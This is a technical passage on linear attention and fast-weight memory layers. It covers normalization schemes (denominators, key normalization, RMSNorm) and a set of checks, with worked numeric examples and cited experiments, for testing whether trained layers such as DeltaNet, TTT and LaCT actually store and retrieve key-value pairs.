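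Each token's contribution to an output is still exactly its value times its share of the scores. Removing a token is more complicated than in the bare layer, because it requires subtracting the token's key from $z_t$ as well as its outer product from $W_t$, and it changes every other token's share. For example, removing the second pair raises the first token's share of the answer to (1, 0) from 62.5% to 100%.

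### Negative scores

A weighted average makes sense only if the weights are not negative, but dot products are often negative. For the query (1, −2), the example's scores are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the output is −1 divided by 0. Nearby queries give finite but meaningless answers. The text contains only the values 1 and 2, yet the output is −10.5 for (1, −1.9) and 14.5 for (1, −2.1).

The original linear transformer avoided this with the feature map ELU + 1, but this map makes keys more alike. In the example, the query (1, 0) then scores exactly 5 against both keys, so the layer returns the plain average, 1.5. For the query (0.6, 0.8) it returns 1.54, so it hardly distinguishes the two keys. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) see a benefit in dropping the denominator because the feature map can then produce entries of either sign.

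The mLSTM, which Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a denominator but stops it from getting close to zero:

$$y_t = \frac{W_t q_t}{\max(|z_t^\top q_t|, \, 1)}$$

Here $W_t$ and $z_t$ use the same gates, and the layer then multiplies the result by an output gate. With all gates set to 1, the query (0.5, 0) reads 0.8 from the memory of ones. This is below the threshold, so the layer divides by 1 and returns 1.1, as the bare memory would. The query (1, 0) reads 1.6, which is above the threshold, so the layer divides by 1.6 and returns 1.375. Longer queries in that direction also return 1.375. The mLSTM thus acts as a matrix memory unless $|z_t^\top q_t|$ exceeds the threshold, when it returns a ratio. Even then it is not quite a smoother, because the absolute value makes the answer reverse when the query is reversed, as in a matrix memory.

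*2Mamba2Furious* (Mongaras and Larson, 2026) instead squares each score. A square cannot be negative, so keys and queries can keep their signs and the layer can use a denominator again. However, the memory must be much larger, because it needs a feature for every product of two key entries.

| Layer | Query (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (1, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No denominator | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 | −1 |
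| Denominator | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.375 | undefined |
| Denominator with ELU + 1 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| mLSTM, gates at 1 | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.375 | −1 |
| Denominator with squared scores | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Least squares | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2.5 |

### Why designers dropped the denominator

Schlag and colleagues raised the first objections to normalization in 2021, when they introduced DeltaNet. They noted that the sum of positive keys in the denominator grows with every token, which may cause instability. In the purely additive layer, the numerator also grows, so the growth cancels in exact arithmetic. The growth does not cancel in DeltaNet, because the memory receives only corrections while the denominator still adds every key in full.

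If DeltaNet divides by the denominator both when it computes the error and when it produces the output, it gives wrong answers even when the text repeats a single pair, such as (1, 0) → 1. The first answer is 1. At the second occurrence the error is zero, so the layer writes nothing, but the denominator rises from 1 to 2 and the answer falls to 0.5, where it stays. In the two-pair example, this version ends up returning 1 for every query, even for the newest key, whose value is 2. This happens because the denominator averages the errors written so far, both of which are 1 here, but corrections have to be summed to be useful.

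In experiments on Wikipedia text, DeltaNet without positional encodings had a test perplexity of 31.2 with the denominator and 31.1 without it. With positional encodings, the figures were 32.1 and 31.5. The denominator became an obstacle when the memory was carried over from one training segment to the next, because the running sum grew too large. In that setting, however, removing the denominator hurt the additive layer, raising its perplexity from above 260 to above 1,600.

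*The Devil in Linear Transformer* (Qin, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that normalization can make the gradients of linear attention arbitrarily large during training. If $p_j$ is a token's share of the scores and $S$ is their sum, the derivative of $p_j$ with respect to the token's own score is $(1 - p_j)/S$. In softmax attention the corresponding derivative is $p_j (1 - p_j)$, which never exceeds 1/4. For two scores of 0.001, the derivative is 250 in linear attention and 0.25 in softmax attention.

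Qin and colleagues state their bound in terms of the individual score, $1/(4|s|)$, which makes very large gradients seem more common than they are. A small score does not produce a large gradient if the sum of the scores is large. With positive features, this sum grows as the text gets longer, so very large gradients should occur mainly near the beginning, or where almost all features are close to zero.

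The measurements support the claim that training is less steady with the denominator. Across 50,000 training steps, the relative standard deviation of the gradients was 0.58 with ELU + 1 and a denominator, 0.25 for softmax attention and 0.20 for a layer that normalizes its output instead. The finished models performed similarly, with a perplexity of 4.98 with the denominator and 4.94 with output normalization. Using neither the denominator nor output normalization gave a perplexity of 797.

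Mao (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Transformers into Decaying Fast Weights*, measured the effect of normalization separately for each update rule. Mao replaced the attention in a trained GPT-2 model with recurrent layers that had only four features per key, then trained the whole model further. The table gives the resulting perplexities, compared with 14.5 for the original model.

| Update | ReLU features, denominator | ReLU features, no denominator | No feature map, no denominator |
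| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 22.6 | diverged | 20.0 |
| Delta rule | 21.6 | 20.1 | diverged |
| Scalar gate | diverged | 19.7 | 17.1 |

The additive layer with positive features needed the denominator, while the other two rules did better without it. Mao suspects that the gated layer diverged because it divided by very small sums, though adding small constants to the divisor did not help. The additive layer also diverged with a denominator and signed features, as expected from the query (1, −2). The additive layer's best result, 20.0, came without normalization, using value weights scaled down by a factor of 512 at the start. So at least in this test, the additive layer needed the denominator largely to control scale. Mao cautions that the findings may not carry over to models trained from scratch.

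Mongaras and Larson have since made that comparison in models of about 300 million parameters. With ReLU features, their 2026 ablation gave a test loss of 3.03 with the denominator and 3.06 with output normalization, a difference of about 3% in perplexity. Other components had much larger effects. Output normalization without ReLU gave a loss of 3.13, which a learned decay lowered to 2.88 and a convolution over two tokens lowered to 2.93. They still chose output normalization for their further experiments because it allows scores of either sign.

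The denominator therefore seems to have been an adequate normalizer for its original layer. It fell out of use because it does not suit error correction or signed keys, and because output normalization performs almost as well.

### Normalizing keys and queries

Dividing a key by its length before writing it to memory is a feature map, $\phi(k) = k/|k|$, so every exact statement about the bare layer still holds as long as the keys are recorded after this step. Dividing the query by its length as well keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token's contribution to the additive layer's output can be longer than its value.

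In the additive layer, the length of a key only sets how strongly the layer writes. Under the delta rule, the key's length also sets the step size, because each write corrects a fraction $\beta_t |k_t|^2$ of the error on the key-value pair being written. If keys have length one and $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1, this fraction is at most 1, so the write cannot overshoot.

Dividing the step size by the squared key length, as normalized least mean squares does, gives the same protection but produces a different memory. For example, with the key (2, 0), the value 1 and $\beta = 1$, a layer that normalizes its keys stores the value under (1, 0), and its memory is (1, 0). A layer that divides the step size by 4 ends with the memory (0.5, 0), which returns 1 for the original key. The first layer would return 2 for that key if the query were not normalized.

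Zhang and colleagues take the second approach in their continual learning paper. For a loss with a penalty of strength $\lambda_t$ on the size of the memory, their step size is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\beta_t}{|k_t|^2 + \lambda_t + \varepsilon}$$

where $k_t$ is whichever key the layer writes with and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They prove that for any $\beta_t$ between 0 and 2, a step lowers the loss on its own pair unless the gradient is already zero. The guarantee does not extend to the total over all pairs. Suppose that the first pair of the example has occurred ten times before the second arrives. With $\beta = 1$ and no penalty, the new write removes a loss of 0.98 on the second pair but adds 0.35 for each of the ten earlier occurrences, so the total rises from 0.98 to 3.53.

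In layers with an inner-product loss, a similar division only limits the size of each write. That loss has no curvature, so no step can overshoot a minimum.

Schlag and colleagues originally divided keys and queries by the sum of their entries, which their feature map had made non-negative. Their reason was a balance between writing and removing. One can read any matrix as a memory that files each of its columns under one coordinate axis. Writing $w^{(a)}$ for column $a$ and $k_a$ for entry $a$ of the key, a delta-rule update with $\beta = 1$ changes the column by

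$$k_a \Big( v - \sum_b k_b \, w^{(b)} \Big)$$

The update adds the new value to column $a$ with weight $k_a$ and subtracts the old columns with a total weight of $k_a \sum_b k_b$. These weights are equal when the entries of the key sum to one, so the layer replaces a weighted average of its columns with the new value. In "Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers", the language models diverged without this key normalization, whether or not they used a denominator.

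Dividing a key by the sum of its entries also bounds the step, but it can make writes very weak. If non-negative entries add up to 1, the squared length of the key is at most 1 and can be as small as 1 divided by the number of entries. The key (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.43, 0.57), with a squared length of 0.51, so a write at full strength corrects only about half of the error. For a key with 128 equal entries, it corrects less than 1%. Normalizing by length, as later versions of DeltaNet do, makes the corrected fraction of the error exactly $\beta_t$ for every key.

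### Normalizing the output

Most current layers leave the readout $y = W_t q_t$ undivided and pass it through RMSNorm, which scales a vector by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y)_a = \frac{g_a \, y_a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_b y_b^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The factors $g_a$ are trained and the same for every token. Normalizing when reading from a fast memory is older than linear transformers. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Jimmy Ba and colleagues applied the related layer normalization when their network read its fast memory, because the dot products of stored vectors could vanish or explode. This normalization made the memory less sensitive to the learning rate and decay.

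The memory interpretation is exact until the division, which preserves the readout's direction (apart from the fixed factors $g_a$) but not its length. When the values are single numbers, as in the two-pair example, only the sign remains, so 2.2 and 2.6 both become 1. When the values are vectors, later parts of the network can still use the proportions in which the two values were mixed. For example, if the first value is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 2), reading with the first key gives (1, 1.2) and reading with the second gives (0.6, 2). With $g_a = 1$, RMSNorm turns these into (0.91, 1.09) and (0.41, 1.35).

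RMSNorm removes information about how well the query matched the stored keys. A query that is a hundred times shorter, or that barely overlaps with any stored key, produces a normalized output of the same size as a perfect match, unless the readout is so small that $\varepsilon$ matters. Normalization also removes information about how many times a text has repeated an isolated key-value pair. A researcher who wants to know whether a head's query matched a stored key must therefore record the readout before RMSNorm.

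Output normalization also makes a positive denominator redundant. The denominator divides the whole readout by one positive number, and RMSNorm cancels any such scaling. A head that applies both therefore computes the same outputs as a head with RMSNorm alone, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

Layers differ in what they normalize. In the Mamba-2 code, as Mongaras and Larson describe it, the layer first adds a multiple of the current value to the readout and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a gate computed from the token. It then joins all heads into one vector and applies RMSNorm to that vector. The normalization therefore removes only the total length, and one head's output can still be longer than another's. However, the gate changes the direction of each readout before the normalization.

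Lu and colleagues found that a layer still needs output normalization even when its feature map keeps every score positive and bounded. Removing it raised perplexity from 33.9 to 40.6 for a gated layer trained from scratch, and from 36.9 to 73.0 for one starting from pretrained weights. They suspect that without the denominator, the variance of the readout still depends on the length of the text.

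Discarding the output vector's length may matter little to a language model. Mongaras and Larson (2025) removed the denominator from softmax attention and instead divided each output by its vector length. In models of about 300 million parameters, the loss closely followed that of ordinary attention on three datasets. Replacing the denominator with a learned gate and dividing by the number of tokens did slightly worse and caused spikes in the loss. The gate is computed from the token and does not depend on the actual size of the sum, which may be why it was harder to train.

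### Does output normalization replace the missing inverse?

Wang and colleagues connect output normalization with the inverse key matrix that linear attention leaves out. They bound the length of a least-squares output by

$$|y_t| \le \frac{|q_t| \sum_i |v_i| \, |k_i|}{\mu_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the key matrix $C_t$. As a text gets longer, the sum in the numerator grows, but so does $\mu_t$ if the keys continue to cover every direction. Without the inverse, $\mu_t$ drops out and nothing limits the output. In their view, output normalization works because it approximately restores this self-normalizing property.

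In the important case of evenly spread unit keys, the additive memory differs from the least-squares solution only by the factor $t/d$, and RMSNorm removes this factor at every text length. But RMSNorm also removes the magnitude of the least-squares prediction, so the output matches that prediction only in direction.

For other keys, normalization does not recover the direction either. The inverse in least squares acts on the query before the memory is read, so it changes the proportions in which the stored values are mixed. RMSNorm and the denominator both multiply the finished mixture by a single number. With the vector values above, the readout is 50 degrees away from the correct value for the first key and 17 degrees away for the second. Dividing by any number leaves both angles unchanged, while least squares reduces them to zero. Consistent with this, linear attention did worst in Wang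 and colleagues' streaming test even though they had normalized its output.

Least squares is not reliably self-normalizing, either. When two keys are nearly parallel, $\mu_t$ is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful. For example, fitting the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) to the values 1 and 2 gives the row (1, 100), which returns 100 for the query (0, 1). RMSNorm would prevent an output of that size. Output normalization therefore controls scale more strictly than the inverse does, but it does not remove crosstalk.

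### The lost query length

Linear attention also lacks softmax attention's ability to concentrate the weights on the best-matching keys when the query's norm increases. Without normalization, a larger query norm only scales the whole output, and a denominator or RMSNorm cancels that scaling.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Norm×Direction*, consider this cancellation a main reason why linear attention spreads its weights too evenly. In an image model with softmax attention, they found that longer queries went with much more concentrated weights, while the length of the keys had no consistent effect. Their layer, NaLaFormer, puts the length back into the feature map. It scales the query to length one and raises each entry to a power that grows with the original length:

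$$\phi(q) = \Big( \frac{q}{|q|} \Big)^{\lambda (\tau + \tanh |q|)}$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are fixed settings, and a further step handles negative entries. The layer can still use a denominator because the length of $q$ now affects the direction of $\phi(q)$, and division does not cancel that effect.

The complete NaLaFormer model improved ImageNet accuracy by up to 7.5% over comparable models, and its 340-million-parameter language model outperformed Mamba on common-sense tasks. NaLaFormer also changes how the layer handles signs and adds a form of gating, so these results do not show how much the query length contributed.

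The sharpening is also weaker than softmax's, and it depends on the coordinate axes. With $\lambda = \tau = 1$, the power rises from 1 to 2 as the query gets longer, and the smoother's output for the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves from 1.625 to 1.67, slightly closer to the correct value of 2. For the direction (1, 0), the output stays at 1.375 however long the query is, because raising 1 and 0 to any positive power leaves them unchanged.

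## Testing whether a trained layer behaves like the regression

The formulas for memories, gates and normalization also hold for a layer with random weights, so they don't show that a trained model stores useful values under keys and looks them up later. Liu and colleagues concluded from experiments on test-time training layers that those layers don't do this. Five checks on a single head show how far the regression interpretation holds. The first check should be run first because it validates the numbers that the others use.

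### Replaying the recurrence

Record a head's keys, values, queries and gates, run the update formula on them outside the model, and compare the result with the head's own readout. The recording has to come after any convolution, feature map or scaling, and the comparison has to come before output normalization. If the formula is right, the two agree at every token up to rounding. If it is wrong, the pattern of disagreement often reveals what the software does instead. Suppose that each token in the two-pair example queries the memory with its own key:

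| Formula in the software | Readout at first token | Readout at second token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 1 | 2.6 |
| Additive, reading before writing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Additive with a decay of 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Additive with a denominator | 1 | 1.625 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 2 |

All but one of these formulas agree on the first token, so the comparison needs a long text.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) reports a check of this kind, run after converting the test-time training models of Sun and colleagues to another software library. On small synthetic models, the converted and original computations differed by at most 6.3 parts in ten million. Hu also planted seven errors in the conversion, and the check caught all seven. This precaution is worth copying because a check that has never failed may be unable to detect errors.

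The released code for these models also departs from the plain delta rule in three ways. The target is $v_t - k_t$ instead of $v_t$, the layer normalizes its prediction before computing the error, and it computes the errors for 16 tokens at a time from the same memory. A replay that used the textbook formula would therefore fail, which would reveal all three differences.

A passed replay confirms only that the formula matches the code. A head with random weights passes too.

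### Measuring the key matrix

*Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes linear attention as a linear regression fitted with a "whitened design matrix approximation", so the layer treats its keys as if they were uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. We can test this assumption by recording a head's keys and computing the eigenvalues of the key matrix $C_t$ at several points in the text. The assumption holds well enough if the eigenvalues are nearly equal, whatever their size, because later parts of the network can correct a common scale. It fails if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

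Random keys give a baseline for comparison. For $n$ random unit keys with $d$ entries, the eigenvalues of $\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ lie roughly between $(\sqrt{n/d} - 1)^2$ and $(\sqrt{n/d} + 1)^2$. With $d = 128$, the largest is about 3.7 times the smallest after 1,280 tokens and 1.5 times after 12,800. Chance would not explain a ratio in the hundreds in a trained head at these lengths.

An uneven key matrix matters only if the model's queries use the affected directions. A useful test is to fit least squares to the recorded pairs, with a small ridge term, and compare the directions of its outputs with those of the head's outputs for those queries. Each head needs its own comparison because in MesaNet only one or two heads per layer had very uneven key matrices.

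*Don't Read Everything* (2026) tested a trained Gated DeltaNet with 500 million parameters on long texts with a planted fact, measuring how strongly each token's key overlapped with 16 dominant directions. In all 21 layers, the keys of the fact's distinctive tokens overlapped less with these directions than other keys did, by 0.209 on average. The gap was about half as large in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a softmax model.

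The keys in this model were not evenly spread, and the tokens most worth retrieving lay in directions where the key matrix is small. An additive memory with such keys would return too weak an answer in those directions. Gated DeltaNet corrects errors as it writes, which should reduce the problem, though the measurement covers only the keys, not the answers.

### Comparing queries with stored keys

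If a head retrieves, its query must match the relevant key better than it matches the others. One can test this by planting a fact in a text, asking for it later, and computing the query's score against every earlier key at the token where the model should answer. In a gated layer, each score is then multiplied by the weight the gates have left on that write. The head passes if the planted token's score is well above the rest, and fails if the scores are all similar or the largest ones belong to irrelevant tokens. Unrelated unit vectors with 128 entries typically have dot products of about 0.09 in magnitude, so a score of 0.5 is clearly not due to chance.

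Overall resemblance between queries and keys is a poor test of whether a layer behaves like the regression. In the bare layer, a change of coordinates can make the two sets of vectors look entirely different while leaving every score the same. The delta rule allows fewer such changes, because keys also determine what a write erases. Apart from a change of scale, only rotations and reflections leave that layer's outputs unchanged, so the comparison is more informative. *Q-Delta* (2026) builds on a resemblance between queries and keys. It treats the readout for a query as another prediction of a value and adds the query's error to the update. Its stability proof assumes that queries and keys are suitably aligned.

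One can also start from the content and ask which keys it is stored under. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual DeltaNet*, read the memory from the value side with a vector $e$ that selects some content:

$$W_t^\top e = \sum_{i \le t} k_i \, (v_i^\top e)$$

If the values in the two-pair example are (1, 0) and (0, 2), reading with $e = (0, 1)$ gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the second key. If the values overlap, the read returns a mixture of keys. Qian and colleagues warn that such a read does not generally recover the original keys. It still gives a direction to compare with the query when only the state is available.

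In hybrid models, a linear attention head may fail this check and still contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for one of the values. In the 9-billion-parameter model, retrieval appeared abruptly when the experiment kept softmax layer 19. According to the paper's subtitle, linear attention "builds the query". If so, the matching pair comes from the softmax layer's list of tokens, not from a matrix memory.

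### Removing one write

The most direct test of a memory is to delete something from it. In the additive layer, subtracting $v_i k_i^\top$ changes the answer to a query $q$ by exactly $-v_i (k_i^\top q)$. Removing the second pair of the example leaves the memory (1, 0), so the answer for the second key falls from 2.6 to 0.6 and the answer for the first falls from 2.2 to 1. A head passes the test if each answer changes in proportion to the match between its query and the removed key. The answers for the other keys should stay the same only if those keys are orthogonal to the removed one.

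Under the delta rule, later writes erase part of an earlier one, so removing the earlier write requires subtracting only what is left of it. In the example, the first token wrote (1, 0), and the second token's erasure left (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting this remainder from the final memory (1.84, 1.12) gives (1.2, 1.6), the memory the second pair alone would have produced. Subtracting the original (1, 0) gives (0.84, 1.12), which returns 1.4 for the second key instead of the correct value, 2.

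At the level of the whole model, the head passes if the model can no longer recall the deleted fact but still recalls the others. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) achieved this with a simpler memory, a single vector to which the model adds its key-value bindings. Each text contained five facts. Subtracting one fact's writes lowered accuracy on it from 82.5% to 4.3%, where chance is 3.8%, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. The result was similar for texts four times as long as those in training. The memory's keys are fixed and depend only on the content, so the writes are easy to recompute. In a deep language model, later tokens may already have copied the fact into their own keys and values, and hybrid models also keep the original tokens in their softmax layers. Such models may therefore still answer correctly after the deletion, even if the memory did hold the fact.

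*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) edited single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained language model that uses Gated DeltaNet. Young first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each memory state as a combination of a few learned patterns. Each pattern was an outer product, like the layer's own writes. Young then replaced one write with the best-matching pattern and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's next-token probabilities less than deleting the write did.

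A second test examines the associative-memory interpretation more directly. If a write adds a small outer product to the state, its effect on the score of a possible next word should be the product of three numbers: the decay since the write, the match between the written key direction and the later query, and the match between the written value direction and that word's output vector. For eight learned patterns in one head, this formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. The formula leaves out later erasures, so it should work best when later keys overlap little with the written key direction.

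The results were much weaker elsewhere. When Young chose directions to promote particular words, the formula predicted the sign of the change in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. In the tested heads of Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, the formula's predictions were less accurate than using the average effect every time. In the replacement test on Qwen3.5-4B, the learned pattern beat deletion in 48% of cases, about chance. The experiments show that one can predict the effects of some writes in one small model. Whether the learned patterns are the model's own units of storage remains unproven, since dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared fewer than 1% of their patterns.

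A gentler intervention weakens all old writes at once. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) changes one number per Gated DeltaNet head to speed up or slow down that head's forgetting. Qwen3.5-2B has 288 such numbers. If a head's gate is a constant 0.99, doubling its rate of forgetting reduces the share of a write that remains after 100 tokens from 37% to 13%. The paper points out that the whole state may nevertheless get larger, because writes of opposite sign cancel less. The size of a state is therefore an unreliable measure of how much it retains.

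### Relating the inner error to the model's loss

If the regression reading is right, a memory that fits its stored pairs better should also help the model. One can measure the fit for each pair by its self-recall error, the difference between $v_i$ and what the memory now returns for $k_i$. For the additive layer, it is best to allow one overall scale factor, because the memory grows in magnitude with the length of the text. The inner-product loss can't be used for this check because it keeps falling as the memory grows.

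A head passes if the model predicts worse where the pair it needs has a large self-recall error, and if artificially raising that error raises the model's loss. It fails if the error and the loss are unrelated. The comparison has to hold token position fixed, because both also change along a text for other reasons. LoLA, a method described in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, uses such errors to find the pairs that a linear attention state stores inaccurately, and keeps those pairs in a separate cache.

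Hu intervened in two trained TTT-Linear models, whose memory is a single matrix with a squared-error loss, and tested them on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. One intervention removed the memory's prediction from the error, so the write used the target alone. Another stopped all writes.

| Intervention, without retraining | Perplexity, 760M model | Perplexity, 1.3B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
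| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, size of each write kept | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No writes | 54.18 | 50.56 |

The models clearly depend on what they write, but removing the prediction worsens results by only about 3%. This small effect does not show that error correction hardly matters, because the layers' normalization leaves some error correction in the term that was supposed to contain only the target. The layer scales its prediction to a fixed length before comparing it with the target, so the prediction's original length has no effect on the loss. With the normalization's initial settings, the gradient therefore contains almost no separate prediction term. It consists mainly of the target minus its mean and its component along the prediction. If the prediction has the right direction, the write is zero even after Hu's intervention.

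When Sun and colleagues retrained with errors measured against a more recent memory, perplexity improved by 1.70 points. The two experiments measure different things, but together they suggest that the 3% is an underestimate.

An overwriting test isolates error correction better than perplexity does. The test writes an old value and then a new one to the same key, and checks which value the memory returns. In Hu's simulation with 128-entry keys and a step size of 1, the delta rule returned the new value almost perfectly when the key was identical both times. The additive layer returned neither value more strongly than the other, because it stores both at equal strength.

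The preference for the new value weakened with noisy copies of the key. The cosine between the readout and the new value exceeded the cosine with the old value by 0.74 when the two copies had a cosine of about 0.76, and by 0.38 when the noise was twice as large. Small step sizes also slow overwriting. With a step size of 0.01 and identical keys, if the old value was written 79 times, the new one must also be written 79 times before this difference reaches 0.5. The trained TTT-Linear models typically have step sizes of this order, but the calculation does not apply to them because of their normalization. Hu notes that trained language models still need to be tested on texts in which a fact changes.

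### The case against storage and retrieval

Liu and colleagues studied two architectures whose memories are more complicated than one matrix. LaCT uses a small nonlinear network with three weight matrices and updates it after each large chunk of tokens. ViTTT updates a gated unit and a small convolution. Both use an inner-product loss. They tested a 760-million-parameter LaCT language model, a 114-million-parameter LaCT model that predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, and a 90-million-parameter ViTTT image classifier.

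Two of their experiments changed the layer and retrained the whole model from scratch. One replaced gradient descent in the memory with gradient ascent, so that every update increased the inner loss. The other read the memory with keys instead of queries.

| Version | Language, perplexity | New views, decibels | Images, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
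| Queries replaced by keys | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

(The decibel figure measures how closely a predicted image matches the real one, and higher is better.)

In LaCT models that were already trained, extra gradient steps in the memory lowered the inner loss but made both the language model and the view model steadily worse. In the view model, a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together showed queries and keys in clearly different regions in every layer, and the same was true of values and outputs.

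A layer that stored and retrieved pairs should improve with a better fit, fail when the fit is deliberately made worse, and need queries that resemble its keys. Liu and colleagues found none of this, and conclude that these layers mix features rather than act as a memory that the model writes to and reads from. The experiments are informative about how robust such layers are, but they are weaker tests of memory than they seem.

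### Reversing the gradient

With an inner-product loss, gradient ascent is equivalent to descent with the sign of the value projection $W^V$ reversed, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the result. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to their values, reversing the sign of $W^V$ doesn't reverse the values. Hu proves that ascent and descent can still be equivalent in these layers if the inner network, even a nonlinear one, ends in a linear layer without a bias. Reversing the signs of that layer's starting weights and of the matrix applied to its output, while keeping the values unchanged, makes ascent produce the same output as descent at every token. The equal scores could therefore come from two models that store and retrieve in exactly the same way.

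The proof shows that an equivalent model exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The gradient-ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses the gated unit's gradients but not the convolution's, so a compensating sign change must apply only to the gated unit's branch.

With the delta rule, flipping the sign of the values does not turn ascent into descent. Ascent with the values negated, the reversed rule, adds what the memory already returns for the key to the new value before writing, whereas descent subtracts it. In the two-pair example with $\beta = 1$, the reversed rule writes 2 + 0.6 at the second token, and the memory then returns 3.2 for the newest key and 2.56 for the older one. The additive layer returns 2.6 and 2.2, and the ordinary delta rule returns 2 and 1.84. The difference grows with repetition. With $\beta = 0.35$, after ten occurrences of one pair, the ordinary delta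 rule returns 99% of the correct value, while the reversed rule returns 19 times the correct value.

Hu retrained a small model with this squared loss under both signs, descent and ascent, to classify a new point after seeing 12 labelled examples from eight classes. Over three runs, descent averaged 79.5% and ascent 70.4%. The sign therefore affects accuracy when the write contains an error, though ascent stayed far above the chance level of 12.5%. Each class appears only once or twice in the context, which probably gave the amplification little time to reduce accuracy. The large trained models have not been retrained this way. Reversing the gradient in a finished TTT-Linear model raised its perplexity from 12.77 to 2,596, but this shows only that the rest of the network had adapted to descent.

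### Extra steps after training

A model's slow weights are trained to use a memory built with a certain number of steps, so changing that number after training tests how well they work with a memory built differently. MesaNet, whose solver fits the stored pairs, got worse with fewer steps than in training, and LaCT got worse with more. A mismatch with training explains both results, whereas the idea that a better fit is useless explains only LaCT's. Liu and colleagues also attribute LaCT's decline to this mismatch, so the decline isn't separate evidence against the view that the layer acts as a memory.

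Testing whether a better fit helps requires training the model with the better solver. MesaNet and Preconditioned DeltaNet were trained this way and improved slightly, mostly on recall.

The finding doesn't carry over in its original form to a single additive matrix, because extra steps only enlarge the whole memory by one factor. Output normalization cancels that factor, so the model's predictions should not change. Under the delta rule with unit keys, $m$ steps on one pair are equivalent to a single step of size $1 - (1-\beta)^m$. Two steps turn a write strength of 0.5 into 0.75. The extra steps make the memory fit the newest pair more closely, but they override the write strength set by the slow weights and increase interference with older pairs.

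### Reading with keys instead of queries

Liu and colleagues expected the replacement of queries by keys to be ruinous in an ordinary attention layer, but they did not train a softmax model with the same change for comparison. The replacement also doesn't abolish retrieval by similarity. In a bare layer it gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i^\top k_t)$$

which returns the values of earlier tokens whose keys resemble the current one. This is a memory with a restriction. A token can no longer label its own entry in one way and search for something else. For images, where similar patches may well be relevant to each other, that restriction may cost little.

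Using the key as the query should hurt more when the task is to recall the next word. In the text "Hakuna Matata Hakuna", a layer can predict the next word by storing "Matata" under "Hakuna" and then looking up "Hakuna". If the key comes from the previous token and also serves as the query, the last token looks up "Matata" and retrieves "Hakuna". If the key comes from the current token, the lookup also returns "Hakuna". Other layers can compensate by moving information between tokens first, so a good perplexity for the whole model does not show that queries are useless in each layer.

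Liu and colleagues instead attribute the result to the inner network changing between writing and reading, so that the same key produces a different vector each time. This explanation applies only if the inner network has layers before its last matrix and updates them. A single-matrix memory has no such earlier layers, so the key and query would be the same vector. The table's results are for the complete LaCT and ViTTT layers, so the effect on a bare linear attention layer remains unknown.

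The separate regions for queries and keys are even less informative when the memory is a single matrix. An invertible change of coordinates can separate queries from keys without changing any score, and a map of nearby points does not show dot products. The separation is a more serious concern for a nonlinear inner network, which can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. In the single-matrix case, scoring individual queries against individual keys, as in the third check, would answer the question directly.

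### Linear attention is also a memory

Liu and colleagues describe their layers as learned linear attention rather than memory, rewriting the output as $\hat{q}\,(S_0 + \sum_i \hat{k}_i^\top \hat{v}_i)$, with vectors written as rows. For a single matrix, this sum is also an associative memory, so "mixing features" and "retrieving values by key" describe the same calculation.

For deeper inner networks, the rewritten form matches linear attention less closely than it appears to. The vectors $\hat{k}_i$ and $\hat{q}$ depend on inner weights that earlier tokens have changed, so removing one token alters the keys of all later ones. In linear attention, a layer's keys depend only on its input vectors. LaCT also orthogonalizes each update, which evens out the strength of its different directions. The derivation orthogonalizes each outer product separately, but the layer orthogonalizes their sum,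 which is not equivalent. In the two-pair example, the memory has a single row, so orthogonalizing just scales a row to length one. Orthogonalizing the sum gives (0.81, 0.59), while orthogonalizing each pair and then adding the results gives (1.6, 0.8), which points in another direction.

Their step-by-step simplification of LaCT is more convincing, because it retrains a model at every stage. The perplexities below are for the language model.

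| Change, added to those above it | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Original LaCT | 16.43 |
| Update only the last matrix | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 |
| Replace the inner network with one matrix | 16.23 |
| Remove the learned step size | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 |

Updating the earlier matrices of the inner network hurt performance. On the language task, a single matrix did slightly better than the nonlinear network it replaced, though the view model lost 0.22 decibels at the same step. The final row is plain linear attention, and the step leading to it reduces performance the most. LaCT's gain over linear attention in language modelling therefore came largely from reshaping the writes, not from a deeper memory. This supports applying the single-matrix analysis to such models, with the caveat that orthogonalized writes are no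 longer simple sums.

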